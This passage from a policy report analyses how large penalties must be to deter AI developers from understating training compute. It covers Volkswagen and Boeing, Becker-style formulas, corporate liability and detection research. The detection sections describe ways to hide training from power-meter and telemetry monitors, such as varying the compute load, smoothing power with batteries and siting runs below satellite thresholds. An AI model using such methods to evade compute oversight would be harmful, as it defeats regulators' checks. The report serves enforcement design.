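| Criminal penalty | $2.8 billion, based on losses to others | $243.6 million, based on savings, and later the same again |
| Longest US prison term | Seven years | None |
| Most senior person punished | Audi's chief executive: suspended sentence | Boeing's chief executive: $1 million civil payment, over statements to investors |

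The regulator's normal review did not catch the false information in either case. Volkswagen's cars were on public roads, where anyone with the right equipment could test them. A finished AI model gives outsiders much weaker evidence of how many operations were used to train it, so a university could not easily expose a false declaration the way West Virginia University's tests exposed Volkswagen. An AI accident might prompt investigators to check the training records, just as the Lion Air crash prompted an investigation of Boeing, but by then the declaration would have failed in its purpose.

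Both companies also kept the benefits of their lies for years. After Volkswagen's admission, prosecutors took 16 months to reach a settlement, which was quick for a case of that size but far longer than the 44 days of hidden fine-tuning in the earlier example.

It is hard to say whether the penalties exceeded the gains. Volkswagen paid more than $20 billion in US penalties and compensation, or about $34,000 per affected car sold there, which is more than a new diesel Jetta cost. But the company had installed the software in 11 million cars worldwide, and its estimated total cost of just over €30 billion comes to about €2,700 per car. Boeing's first criminal penalty only matched what it had saved. The grounding cost it far more, and by early 2020 the company put that cost at over $18 billion. An AI developer caught misreporting would suffer a similar loss only if the authority stopped it from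 using the model.

Engineers and middle managers received most of the punishment in the Volkswagen case. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million in 2022 to settle SEC claims that he had misled investors after the first crash, and the company paid $200 million. Neither admitted wrongdoing, and no Boeing executive faced criminal charges for what the company had told the FAA.

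The strength of the evidence probably explains much of the difference between the employees' cases. Volkswagen's software detected government tests and changed the car's behaviour during them, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason to write such software. The case against Forkner depended heavily on how a jury read his messages. A hidden training run could produce either kind of evidence. A second set of compute logs made for inspectors would be as damning as Volkswagen's software, while a chat message in which someone wrote that the declared total "looks low" would allow the kind of defence that worked for Forkner.

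### What the cases cannot show about deterrence

Volkswagen's engineers chose to cheat in about 2006, when no carmaker had paid anything close to $4.3 billion for a false emissions report. They had no reason to expect a penalty that large, so their decision doesn't show that such a penalty fails to deter. If carmakers have reported honestly since the scandal, the larger fine may not be the reason, because regulators also began testing more cars on the road, which made cheating more likely to be caught.

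At least one company kept cheating after Volkswagen's guilty plea. Hino Motors, a truck maker owned by Toyota, admitted in 2025 that its engineers had altered or invented emissions data in applications to US regulators between 2010 and 2019. Hino is only one company, and others may have quietly stopped.

The larger problem is that both cases are well known because the deception was discovered. As with chemical declarations, nobody knows how many false reports went undetected, so a $4.3 billion penalty could be either a serious threat or a remote one to a firm considering a false report. The uncertainty would be greater for AI training, where a false compute figure might never be exposed by something like a failed road test or a crash.

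## How large must a penalty be to make truthful reporting pay?

A fine deters a calculating developer only if it is at least as large as the gain from lying divided by the chance of having to pay. If a lie is worth $200 million and the chance of paying is one in ten, the fine must be at least $2 billion, far above the cap for a single false statement in California or New York. The required fine falls quickly as detection improves. Research from 2026, so far based only on simulations, suggests that power meters could catch most training runs hidden in a known data centre. If a company cannot pay a large enough fine, the authority needs better detection or other sanctions, such as deleting the model or withdrawing permission to train.

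### The gain divided by the chance of paying

The basic argument comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to end up better off than they would by using their time and resources in other ways. Suppose a developer gains G by lying in a training declaration and keeps that gain whatever happens. The authority imposes a fine F with probability p. On average, the lie earns the developer G − pF. To make lying unprofitable, the fine must satisfy:

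F ≥ G / p

With G = $200 million and p = 0.1, the fine must be at least $2 billion. A $500 million fine would still leave the developer $150 million ahead on average, because its expected payment would be only $50 million. Reaching $2 billion would take 2,000 violations at the SB 53 cap, or 800,000 at the $2,500 per violation that California seeks in its suit against OpenAI.

The formula also shows which lies an existing penalty cap can deter. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, so at p = 0.1 it deters lies worth up to €60 million. At the same p, one maximum penalty under SB 53 deters lies worth up to $100,000.

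The gain is the extra profit from the forbidden training minus the cost of the computing power (about $42 million for the hidden fine-tuning in the earlier example). A net gain of $200 million is only an illustration and may be low. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a few weeks' lead over a competitor were worth $1 billion in profit, the fine would have to be $10 billion.

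The probability p is the chance that the developer pays the fine, which is lower than the chance that someone discovers the lie. If inspectors discover half of all lies and can prove 40% of those in court, p is 0.2. Delay also weakens the fine. Volkswagen settled with US prosecutors more than eight years after its deception began. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would treat a $2 billion fine due in eight years as a cost of about $930 million today. The fine would have to be about $4.3 billion to have the same effect as a $2 billion fine paid immediately.

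In this formula, doubling the chance of paying has the same effect as doubling the fine. But Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a change in the probability of conviction than to a change in the punishment. If that holds for AI developers, a government would do better to spend money on inspections than to rely on a very large fine that it rarely imposes, even though inspections cost more than raising the fine.

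The formula describes a developer that lies whenever lying is profitable, but many companies also obey the law for other reasons. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that outlawing frontier AI research would reduce the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. A moratorium must still deter companies that would lie if it were profitable, because one illegal training run could defeat its purpose.

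### Deleting the model

An authority that discovers an illegal run could make the developer delete the resulting model. If deletion wipes out the whole gain, the developer keeps G only when it escapes punishment, and otherwise just pays the fine. Lying then earns (1 − p)G − pF on average, so the fine must satisfy:

F ≥ G(1 − p) / p

Deletion costs a developer that gets caught another $200 million, so it reduces the necessary fine by that amount. With the same figures, the fine must still be at least $1.8 billion. The reduction makes little difference when detection is rare, but if the chance of paying is 90%, it lowers the necessary fine from about $222 million to $22 million.

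The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping users' photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it developed from users' photos. In 2022 the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected illegally, and paid $1.5 million. Both cases concerned how the companies obtained or used personal data, so a declaration law should expressly authorise deletion for undeclared training.

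Deletion rarely removes the whole gain. By the time the authority acts, the developer may have sold access to the model for months, learned which training methods work, or used the model's output to train a successor. If the developer keeps half of the $200 million gain, the necessary fine rises from $1.8 billion to $1.9 billion. A deletion order should therefore cover copies and any models trained on the illegal model's output. The authority could also take the revenue the developer has earned from the model. Deletion works best before release, when the developer has earned nothing from the model and no customers depend on it.

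### Making it pay to admit a breach

A developer that has already exceeded its limit has to decide whether to admit it. Suppose an admitted breach carries a penalty V, and a developer that conceals the breach and gets caught pays V plus an extra penalty L for lying. Admitting the breach costs V for certain, while concealing it costs p(V + L) on average. Telling the truth is at least as cheap if:

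L ≥ V(1 − p) / p

If V is $50 million and p is 0.2, L must be at least $200 million. At that minimum, a developer caught lying would pay $250 million in total. Because the chance of being caught is one in five, the expected cost of lying is $50 million, the same as the cost of admitting the breach.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) reaches this condition by adding self-reporting to Becker's model. It shows that an authority can charge people who report themselves the amount they would have expected to pay by staying silent. This leaves the incentive to break the rule unchanged and saves the authority money, because it doesn't need to investigate anyone who reports.

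If the penalty for an admitted breach (V) is too low, a developer can profit by deliberately breaking the limit and then confessing. If an illegal run is worth $200 million and V is $50 million, the developer makes $150 million, however large the penalty for lying (L) is. V must therefore be at least as large as the gain, unless the authority takes the gain away. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalties for this breach could be $200 million for a developer that confesses and $2 billion for one that conceals it. A lower V is safe for mistakes that bring no profit, or when the developer reports an overrun early enough for the authority to stop it.

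Existing discounts for coming forward may be too small. The False Claims Act reduces damages from triple to double for a company that confesses. Ignoring per-claim penalties and other costs, the company can expect to save money by confessing only if it thinks its chance of getting caught is at least two-thirds. A declaration law would need a much larger discount to persuade a developer that expects to escape detection.

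The discount should end once an investigation starts. Otherwise a developer could keep quiet and confess only when inspectors ask for its records. Suppose half of the developers that would get caught see the investigation coming and confess in time to pay only V. In the example with a 20% chance of getting caught, L would have to double to $400 million to make an early confession worthwhile.

Becker, like Kaplow and Shavell, looks for the best trade-off between harm and the cost of enforcement, and their solutions usually leave some people breaking the rule. Kaplow and Shavell add that if an act's harm exceeds any possible benefit, ideally nobody would commit it, although deterring everyone may still cost too much. The case for a moratorium on dangerous training rests on the harm being that large, so its penalties should aim to make every material lie unprofitable.

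The table applies the three formulas with a gain of $200 million and a penalty of $50 million for an admitted breach.

| Chance of paying | Minimum fine if the developer keeps the gain | Minimum fine if deletion removes the gain | Minimum extra penalty for concealing a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 billion | $19.8 billion | $4.95 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $1.8 billion | $450 million |
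| 20% | $1 billion | $800 million | $200 million |
| 50% | $400 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| 90% | $222 million | $22 million | $6 million |

### How likely is detection?

Nobody has measured the chance of detecting a false training declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary approach all depend on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of these governments has set up an independent technical check. Detection therefore now depends mostly on insiders coming forward and on what officials find when they request records.

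Among the better tools, Ansari rates physical inspections and cloud providers' billing records as usable now. Tamper-resistant counters inside chips, which could record every operation, would take chip companies an estimated 18 months to four years to develop. The counters would then need another four years to become widespread enough.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into checking that declared computing is what the developer claims, and checking that no undeclared computing takes place. They describe six largely independent ways to do this:

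- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Several weak checks can make detection likely when combined. If each of the six checks had a hypothetical 30% chance of exposing a lie and they worked independently, together they would expose it 88% of the time. But the last three may fail together if the few people who know about the run are loyal. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to get around the first three until researchers solve several technical problems.

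The best recent detection figures come from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). During training, thousands of chips compute together at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Inference (running a finished model for users) usually has no steady rhythm, so an outside power meter could detect training in a data centre that claims to be doing only inference. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, but a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research can track it. If the operator doesn't try to hide the training, the method detects at least 96% of simulated training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

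Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to disguise training. The only one that regularly worked was drastically varying how much computing the chips do in each cycle. The best version concealed training in 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected 87% of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to get the same result by 93%. If this held at larger scale, the 44 days of hidden fine-tuning would take 85 days and cost about $39 million more. That would reduce the developer's gain from $200 million to about $161 million, even if nobody found out.

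These results probably overstate the chance of catching a careful developer. The power data came from a computer model, and real data centres run other jobs with a regular rhythm that could cause false alarms. The simulation also picked the speed of each training cycle at random, but the disguise worked much better at some speeds than at others, and a developer that knew this could choose one of those. It could also use batteries to smooth out its power use, although a second meter between the batteries and the chips would solve that problem.

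Sensors inside the chips would give the authority more information. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports tests using signals such as temperature, power and memory use, recorded in 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The software was 98.2% accurate overall at distinguishing training from other work, but only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised jobs. If developers own the chips, the method also needs hardware that stops them from falsifying the readings.

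Neither method would necessarily reveal that a declared run was larger than the developer said. Suppose the developer declares 117 days of training, then secretly fine-tunes on the same chips for the next 44 days while claiming to serve customers. A power meter could expose this. But if the developer instead gets the extra 3 × 10^25 operations from faster chips during the declared period, the meter would show training when the authority expects it. Total energy use gives only a rough limit on the number of operations, as Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge. The authority would have to rerun parts of the declared training or compare the developer's code, chip logs and internal records. Scher suggests that inspectors could demand meeting notes, code changes and records of chip use, and compare them with the models the company releases.

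A developer might also train at a site the authority doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100 chips), but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could do the hidden fine-tuning in about 88 days.

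The developer will choose the method of concealment with the lowest chance of detection, so the fine has to be large enough to deter that one. If power meters caught 87% of runs disguised as inference but audits caught only 10% of runs hidden inside a declared one, a fine of $230 million would deter the first method and leave the second profitable. Deterring the second would take a fine of $2 billion or better audits.

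### When the developer cannot pay

A company cannot pay more than it has. Kaplow and Shavell cap the penalty in their model at the offender's wealth, and the legal scholar John Coffee called the resulting problem the "deterrence trap" in 1981. Suppose a new laboratory has assets of $1 billion and could gain $200 million from a lie. If it has a 10% chance of getting caught, its expected loss is at most $100 million, even if the penalty takes everything it has. Raising the legal maximum to $5 billion would not increase that loss. To deter the lie, the authority would have to raise the chance of making the laboratory pay to at least 20%, or about 17% if it could also remove the gain by deleting the model.

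The fine needed to deter a violation can be unrealistically large for very large developers too. A company worth $2 trillion that expected an illegal run to increase its value by 10% would stand to gain $200 billion. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the necessary fine would be $2 trillion, the company's entire value before the run. The company's lawyers would know that a court is unlikely to impose such a fine.

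Sanctions other than fines can help, especially against start-ups, whose most valuable asset is often the chance to build their next model. If losing its exemption would cost a developer $1 billion in future profits, the fine needed alongside deletion falls from $1.8 billion to $800 million. Suspending the exemption immediately would also reduce the problem of delay.

Cutting off a developer's computing power is already possible if the developer rents it. Ansari notes that cloud companies already suspend customers who break their rules. But a suspended developer can move to a provider in another country, and suspension doesn't affect a developer that owns its chips. Some researchers have proposed chips that need a regularly renewed licence. In one design, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. Such chips would still need years of development, and many governments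 would object to giving another country the power to switch off their computers.

Losing permission is a weak threat to a developer that expects to need only one more training run. It might accept a permanent ban in return for a model that earns money for years, so the authority would have to delete that model too. The threat is also weak if the government depends on the developer, for instance for military work, and would probably restore its permission.

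### Punishing honest mistakes

A very large penalty can discourage the corrections that an authority wants. Suppose the law imposes a $2 billion fine for any false declaration, whether or not the developer corrects it. A developer that discovers an honest counting error can either report it and pay $2 billion, or stay silent and face a 10% chance of the same fine. Silence costs $200 million on average, so even a developer that meant to be truthful has a strong reason to conceal the error.

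Punishing honest developers also weakens the deterrent for dishonest ones. If the authority punishes truthful developers by mistake with probability q, telling the truth no longer avoids the fine, and only the difference between p and q deters lying. The fine must then satisfy:

F ≥ G / (p − q)

If a developer gains $200 million by lying and liars have a 10% chance of being punished, the fine must be at least $2 billion to remove the incentive to lie. If honest developers also have a 3% chance of being punished by mistake, the necessary fine rises to about $2.9 billion. This increase raises the amount honest developers expect to pay from $60 million to $86 million. Some would usefully respond by checking their figures more carefully, but others might abandon legitimate research or move abroad.

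Automated detection could produce many such mistakes if the authority treated every alarm as proof. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that weren't training. Suppose an authority monitored 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were secret training. Even if none of the training were disguised, the software would flag about 99 of the training jobs and 303 of the others, so roughly three in four alarms would be false. The authority should therefore inspect after an alarm and impose a fine only if the inspection confirms the breach.

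The law could protect honest developers by reserving the largest penalties for knowing or reckless falsehoods, but those penalties would then have to be larger. If having to prove knowledge or recklessness cut the chance of fining a liar from 20% to 10%, the necessary fine would double from $1 billion to $2 billion. Requiring developers to keep detailed records would offset some of that increase by making knowledge easier to prove.

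### A simulation of graded penalties

The formulas so far treat a declaration as either true or false, but a developer can also choose how much to lie. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, October 2026) uses a simulation to test a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The declarations in it are about how an AI system will be used, not how it was trained. A company declares how often the system will face each type of task, and an auditor tests it on that mix, so the company can pass more easily by claiming that most tasks will be easy. The regulator later observes the actual tasks and charges a penalty based on a scoring rule, a formula under which the average penalty is lowest when the declaration matches reality.

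deVadoss simulated 500 imaginary cases, or "worlds", with eight types of task and different failure rates. The penalty's weight sets its size relative to the value of passing the audit.

| Penalty weight | Cases in which truth was the best choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 38.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% |
| 10 | 87.6% |
| 20 | 91.4% |

The penalty weight needed to make truth the best choice had a median of 1.33, but it was 13.8 or more in a tenth of cases and reached 939 in the most extreme case. Small lies are hard to eliminate because this penalty depends on the square of the difference between the declaration and the truth. Halving a lie cuts the penalty to a quarter but may cut the benefit only by half, so a small enough lie can still be worth telling. Most of the remaining lies did little harm. At a weight of 10, systems that should have failed the audit passed 0.21% of the time, compared with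 45.7% with no penalty.

Small lies would matter much more for a compute limit. If a developer uses 1.01 × 10^26 operations when the limit is 10^26, it only has to understate its compute by about 1% to make an illegal run look legal. A penalty based on the square of the understatement would need a weight of $2 trillion to cancel a gain of $200 million, because the square of 1% is one ten-thousandth. A declaration law should instead set a large fixed penalty for any knowingly false figure that hides a breach of the limit, and could use a graded penalty for other errors.

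Honest companies also pay the simulated penalty. Under deVadoss's formula, a truthful company at a weight of 10 would pay on average almost eight times what passing the audit is worth, so it would do better not to apply. A regulator could fix this by subtracting from each penalty the amount a company would have paid for a perfectly accurate declaration.

The study involved no real companies or AI systems, and its regulator always sees how companies actually use their systems. An AI authority usually would not see a developer's true compute. If it discovered the true figure only one time in ten, the penalty would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect, raising the median weight from 1.33 to 13.3.

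## When does punishing only the firm fail to deter?

The fines calculated so far fall on the developer, but its employees decide what goes into a declaration. A fine on the firm deters them only if the firm passes the threat on through pay, promotion and dismissal. Passing it on can fail to deter them when they have too little to lose, leave before a false declaration is discovered, or work in teams where nobody knows the whole truth. A very large fine can also discourage a firm from checking its own declarations, because the checks produce evidence against it. The usual remedy is a lower penalty for firms that monitor and report, and the UK has used a version of this against fraud since September 2025.

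### How a fine on the firm reaches its staff

The firm is the natural first target because it owns the illegally trained model and can pay far more than any employee. It also holds the computing logs, assigns the engineers and sets their bonuses. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) adds that a firm can often identify and punish a guilty employee more cheaply than the government can. US law generally holds a company liable for crimes its employees commit at work if they meant to benefit the company, even if they disobeyed instructions.

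Suppose the fine for a false declaration is $2 billion, enough to cancel a $200 million gain if the developer has a one in ten chance of paying it. The developer no longer expects to profit from lying, so it wants its staff to tell the truth. It can warn the head of training that she will lose her job and her unvested shares if she reports a false figure. It can also hold back her bonus until an auditor has checked the total.

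If these threats are strong enough, a separate penalty on her adds nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, prove a version of this for accidents. In their model, a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes will set wages that lead its employees to take the right amount of care, if it can. Government fines on employees don't help if the government can't take more from them than the firm can.

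For training declarations, the argument requires that:

- the expected fine is at least as large as the gain from lying, and the firm can pay it
- the people running the firm care about its profits
- the firm can find out who was responsible
- it can take enough from that person to outweigh what they gain by lying
- the person still has something to lose when the lie comes out
- staff understand the threat and respond to it

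### Staff with too little to lose

Polinsky and Shavell show that a firm may be unable to punish its employees enough to make them take care. In their example, an employee's carelessness raises the chance of a $500,000 accident from 1% to 4%. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort and reduces expected harm by $15,000. The firm can at most withhold the year's pay, so it offers $32,323 if there is no accident and nothing if there is one. A careful employee averages $30,000 after subtracting the cost of effort, while a careless one averages $31,030. The employee therefore takes no care, even though the firm must pay for the whole accident.

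The outcome changes if the government can also fine the employee $100,000. The firm has to raise the wage to $33,333 to make up for the risk, but a careless employee now ends up with only $28,000 on average. The firm's total cost per employee, including accidents, still falls from $50,000 to $38,000. The government can often collect more than an employer could because it can jail people who don't pay.

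The same problem can arise with a deliberate lie. Suppose the head of training earns a $3 million bonus if the model is ready on time, which requires undeclared fine-tuning. If the lie is discovered, the company can take at most $20 million from her. With a 10% chance of discovery, she expects to lose $2 million, for a net gain of $1 million. To deter her, the company would need to be able to take $30 million. Doubling the company's fine to $4 billion doesn't increase the amount it can take from her.

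A larger fine might still lead the company to stop paying bonuses for meeting launch dates. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a larger fine can also help if it leads a firm to watch its staff more closely or to pay them more, so that they have more to lose. Otherwise, they argue, raising a firm's liability above the harm is useful only to offset the chance that the firm escapes liability. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) suggest that prison may be a second-best alternative when a person's assets are too small for a fine to deter them.

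Polinsky and Shavell doubted that even top executives had several million dollars in assets, except perhaps at very large corporations. Senior staff at a frontier developer may be much richer, and unvested shares give their employer more to take away. But wealthy staff can afford to lose their jobs, and money from shares they have already sold is harder to recover.

### Managers who leave and shareholders who pay

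Volkswagen's first criminal settlement in the United States came more than eight years after its deception began. A manager who expects to retire or join a competitor within that time has little reason to fear dismissal. The same is true of a manager who expects to lose their job anyway, and Arlen and Kraakman note that such a manager may benefit from wrongdoing even if the firm doesn't. At an AI developer, such a manager might lead a team that will be shut down unless its next model beats a competitor's.

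There is evidence that certain corporate crimes are more common where pay depends largely on short-term profits. A developer could postpone bonuses for several years, but it might then lose researchers to competitors that pay sooner.

Shareholders bear the cost of a fine. A $2 billion fine costs someone who owns 0.1% of the company $2 million, but it costs the executive who approved the false declaration nothing if she has sold her shares. Investors who bought shares after the false declaration also lose money, although they could not have prevented it.

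In theory, shareholders will replace managers who expose them to fines, but at some companies the founders hold a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can't do this without their support. Founders with large stakes would lose a lot from a fine, which should make firm liability work better. Arlen and Kraakman cite research that publicly held companies are more likely to commit crimes when their managers own less of the business. But a founder who cares more about building the most capable model than about profit might accept a fine that would deter an ordinary investor.

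### When nobody knows the total

A large developer may have one team for pre-training, another for fine-tuning and a compliance officer who fills in the declaration. Suppose the officer asks the pre-training team for its compute, and the team truthfully reports 8 × 10^25 operations. The fine-tuning team plans to use another 3 × 10^25 but has never seen the form. The officer then files an incomplete declaration, although no single person knows that it is incomplete.

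If the law requires proof that a company knew its declaration was false or incomplete, the company may escape punishment. US courts disagree about whether the government can prove a company's knowledge by combining what different employees knew. An appeals court allowed this in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, but in 2010 another refused to accept combined knowledge as proof of knowing fraud under the False Claims Act.

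Penalties on individuals would work even less well here, because none of these employees has been dishonest. A civil penalty that applied whether or not the company knew its declaration was wrong would give it a reason to have one person add up the compute from every team. The law could also require a running total for each model, so that the company couldn't blame a gap between departments.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that an employee who works in a team may also expect to escape internal punishment for a deliberate lie, because the firm can't tell which member was responsible. If the company had only a 50% chance of identifying the head of training as the culprit, it would have to take $60 million from her instead of $30 million to deter the lie.

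### Why a firm may avoid checking

Under strict liability, a firm is penalised for a false declaration however hard it tried to prevent one. Arlen (1994) argues in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that this can discourage firms from monitoring their staff. Monitoring deters some wrongdoing, but it also exposes offences that might have stayed hidden, and the firm is then penalised for them.

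Suppose 20% of a developer's declarations would be false without internal audits, because staff hide overruns from management. The authority would discover one in ten of these. With a $2 billion fine, the developer expects to pay $40 million per declaration. Audits would cut the share of false declarations to 12%, but they would produce reports that insiders can leak and investigators can demand. If these reports raise the chance of discovery to 50%, the developer expects to pay $120 million per declaration.

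The audits prevent 40% of the false declarations but triple the developer's expected fines. They would reduce those fines only if they cut the share of false declarations below 4%. Raising the fine to $4 billion makes the problem worse, because auditing then adds $160 million to the expected fines instead of $80 million.

Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that harsh penalties on professional firms, including the threat of going out of business, might discourage monitoring. The corporate death penalty in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could have this effect if prosecutors used it against developers whose own audits had exposed a violation.

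Arlen and Kraakman propose high penalties, with a large reduction for firms that monitor their staff and report what they find. In the example, auditing pays if a developer that monitors and reports owes less than about $667 million, a third of the full fine. This figure leaves out the cost of the audits, so the discount would have to be somewhat larger.

Arlen and Kraakman would still make a cooperative firm pay a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that it has a reason to prevent wrongdoing as well as report it. Nobody can price the harm from a dangerous model, but substituting the developer's $200 million gain gives a reduced fine of $400 million.

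A developer that has just found a false figure would then save money by reporting the error only if it thought its chance of getting caught was at least 20%. Whistleblower rewards could raise that chance.

The discount also makes a firm's warnings to its staff more believable. Without it, engineers may assume that management will hide whatever the auditors find, because reporting it would be expensive. US sentencing guidelines have offered companies reduced fines for compliance efforts and reporting since 1991, but Arlen and Kraakman concluded in 1997 that the guidelines didn't create the right incentives.

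### The UK's failure to prevent fraud offence

The UK offence of failure to prevent fraud came into force on 1 September 2025, according to Mondaq. It applies when an employee, agent or subsidiary of a large organisation commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation. Prosecutors don't have to prove that directors or senior managers knew about the fraud, according to the Home Office's official guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024). The organisation is guilty, and a court can fine it, unless it proves on the balance of probabilities that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or that it was reasonable to have none.

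One example in the guidance is a company that has a permit to discharge limited pollution into a river and must report its discharges to the Environment Agency. If the head of its technical department falsifies the monitoring system and the company submits false data to avoid penalties, the company could be guilty of failing to prevent fraud, as well as of environmental offences. An AI developer would be in much the same position if one of its engineers altered the software that counts chip operations and the developer submitted a false training declaration.

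The Home Office expects companies to assess their fraud risks, train staff and keep their procedures under review. It suggests asking whether bonuses encourage fraud and whether the company is under pressure to obtain a permit or licence. For an AI developer, a useful assessment would also cover who can edit the compute logs. Following this guidance doesn't guarantee a defence, but a court would rarely accept a company's reasons for not assessing its risks.

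The defence partly answers Arlen's objection, because a developer that audits thoroughly has less to fear from what the audits reveal. But a company with reasonable procedures pays nothing under this offence, whereas Arlen and Kraakman would still charge it a reduced penalty. A moratorium could include the UK defence and still take away the illegally trained model and any profit from it, so the developer would gain nothing from an employee's lie even if its procedures were good.

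The offence also requires an underlying fraud. If prosecutors haven't charged the person responsible, they must still prove to the criminal standard that this person committed fraud. The compliance officer who honestly filed an incomplete total committed no fraud, so the company would not be guilty either. A declaration law would need a separate civil penalty for such cases.

Some AI developers would be too small for the offence to cover. It applies only to organisations that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. A new laboratory with 150 staff, no sales and £5 billion in assets would meet only the asset test. SB 53's penalties would not apply to this kind of company either. A law on AI training could avoid this gap by basing its threshold on compute.

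Nobody yet knows how well the offence works. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins found no reported prosecutions or deferred prosecution agreements nearly a year after the offence took effect. Clifford Chance (2026), another law firm, warns against reading this as a lack of interest in prosecuting, because large fraud investigations usually take years.

Similar UK offences have been enforced slowly. Parliament made it an offence in 2017 to fail to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion, but the tax authority brought its first corporate prosecution only in August 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Eye on economic crime*, 2025). In 2026 the manufacturer Ultra Electronics agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs for failing to prevent bribery (New Law Journal, *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office*, 2026). The investigation took eight years, even though the company had reported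 the suspected corruption itself.

### What companies lose besides the fine

Bad publicity can cost a company much more than the fine. Karpoff, Lee and Martin's *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) examined all 585 US enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation brought against companies between 1978 and 2002. Regulators fined only 47 of the companies. Fines and investor settlements together averaged about $23 million per company across all 585.

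For the 384 companies with enough data, Karpoff and colleagues added up the unusual falls in share price on days when news of the misconduct or the enforcement action came out. These companies lost 38% of their market value on average, and $152.5 billion in total. Legal penalties accounted for about 9% of the total loss, and another 25% came from investors correcting a price that false accounts had inflated. Karpoff and colleagues defined the remaining 67% as lost reputation, which was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

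The reputation figure is what was left after subtracting the other losses, so it also includes management time spent on investigations, the cost of new controls and any errors in the other estimates. The study uses a deliberately cautious method, which probably overstates the price correction and so lowers the reputation figure. It covers only companies that regulators caught, so it can't show how many others were deterred by the prospect of such a loss.

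### Would a confidential lie damage a reputation?

Low fines may deter too little if an authority relies on the market to add a reputational loss and that loss doesn't occur. If a developer always lost 7.5 times its fine in reputation, a $235 million fine would cost it about $2 billion in total. Without the reputational loss, and with a 10% chance of paying, the same fine would deter only lies worth up to $23.5 million to the developer.

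A company suffers reputation losses when investors, customers and suppliers stop trusting it and demand better terms. A false confidential declaration deceives a regulator rather than these groups, and customers may never hear about it. If they do, they may have no reason to doubt that the model works, and might even value it more because it was trained with more compute than the developer declared.

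Later research also finds large reputation losses but suggests that they depend on who was harmed. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found in 2017 that the reputation losses of companies punished by UK financial regulators averaged almost nine times their fines. These losses followed only when the misconduct harmed customers or investors, not third parties. An earlier study by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that US companies accused of environmental violations lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss could be due to damaged reputation.

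A hidden training run is more like pollution than false accounting, because the danger falls mainly on people who have no dealings with the developer. Companies that built products on the model might still leave if they feared that the authority would withdraw it, and a developer that advertises its commitment to safety would have more to lose than others. But an authority shouldn't reduce the fine in the hope that the developer will lose business.

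The regulator could make a reputation loss more likely by publishing each proven violation while keeping the technical details secret. The annual statement to investors suggested earlier would probably have a stronger effect, because a firm that lied to the regulator would also be lying to its investors.

### Do penalties on firms reduce corporate crime?

The broadest evidence is *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. It compares the effects of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of measures. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy had a statistically significant deterrent effect on companies, and the results varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular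 inspections with some cooperation or education, as part of a mix of measures.

The lack of a significant result for punitive sanctions doesn't prove that they have no effect, since the available studies may be too few or too varied to detect one. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praises the researchers' diligence but notes that the studies behind most of the meta-analysis's tests have limits. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), the same four researchers later used their data to show that meta-analysis is problematic when a field defines its subject as loosely as this one defines corporate crime. The research organisation 3ie rates its confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as low.

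The findings are therefore weak evidence about any particular penalty, but they fit the earlier calculation that even a very large fine deters little if developers rarely have to pay it. Regular inspections can also catch honest counting errors, which no fine would deter.

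## Does punishing individuals deter better?

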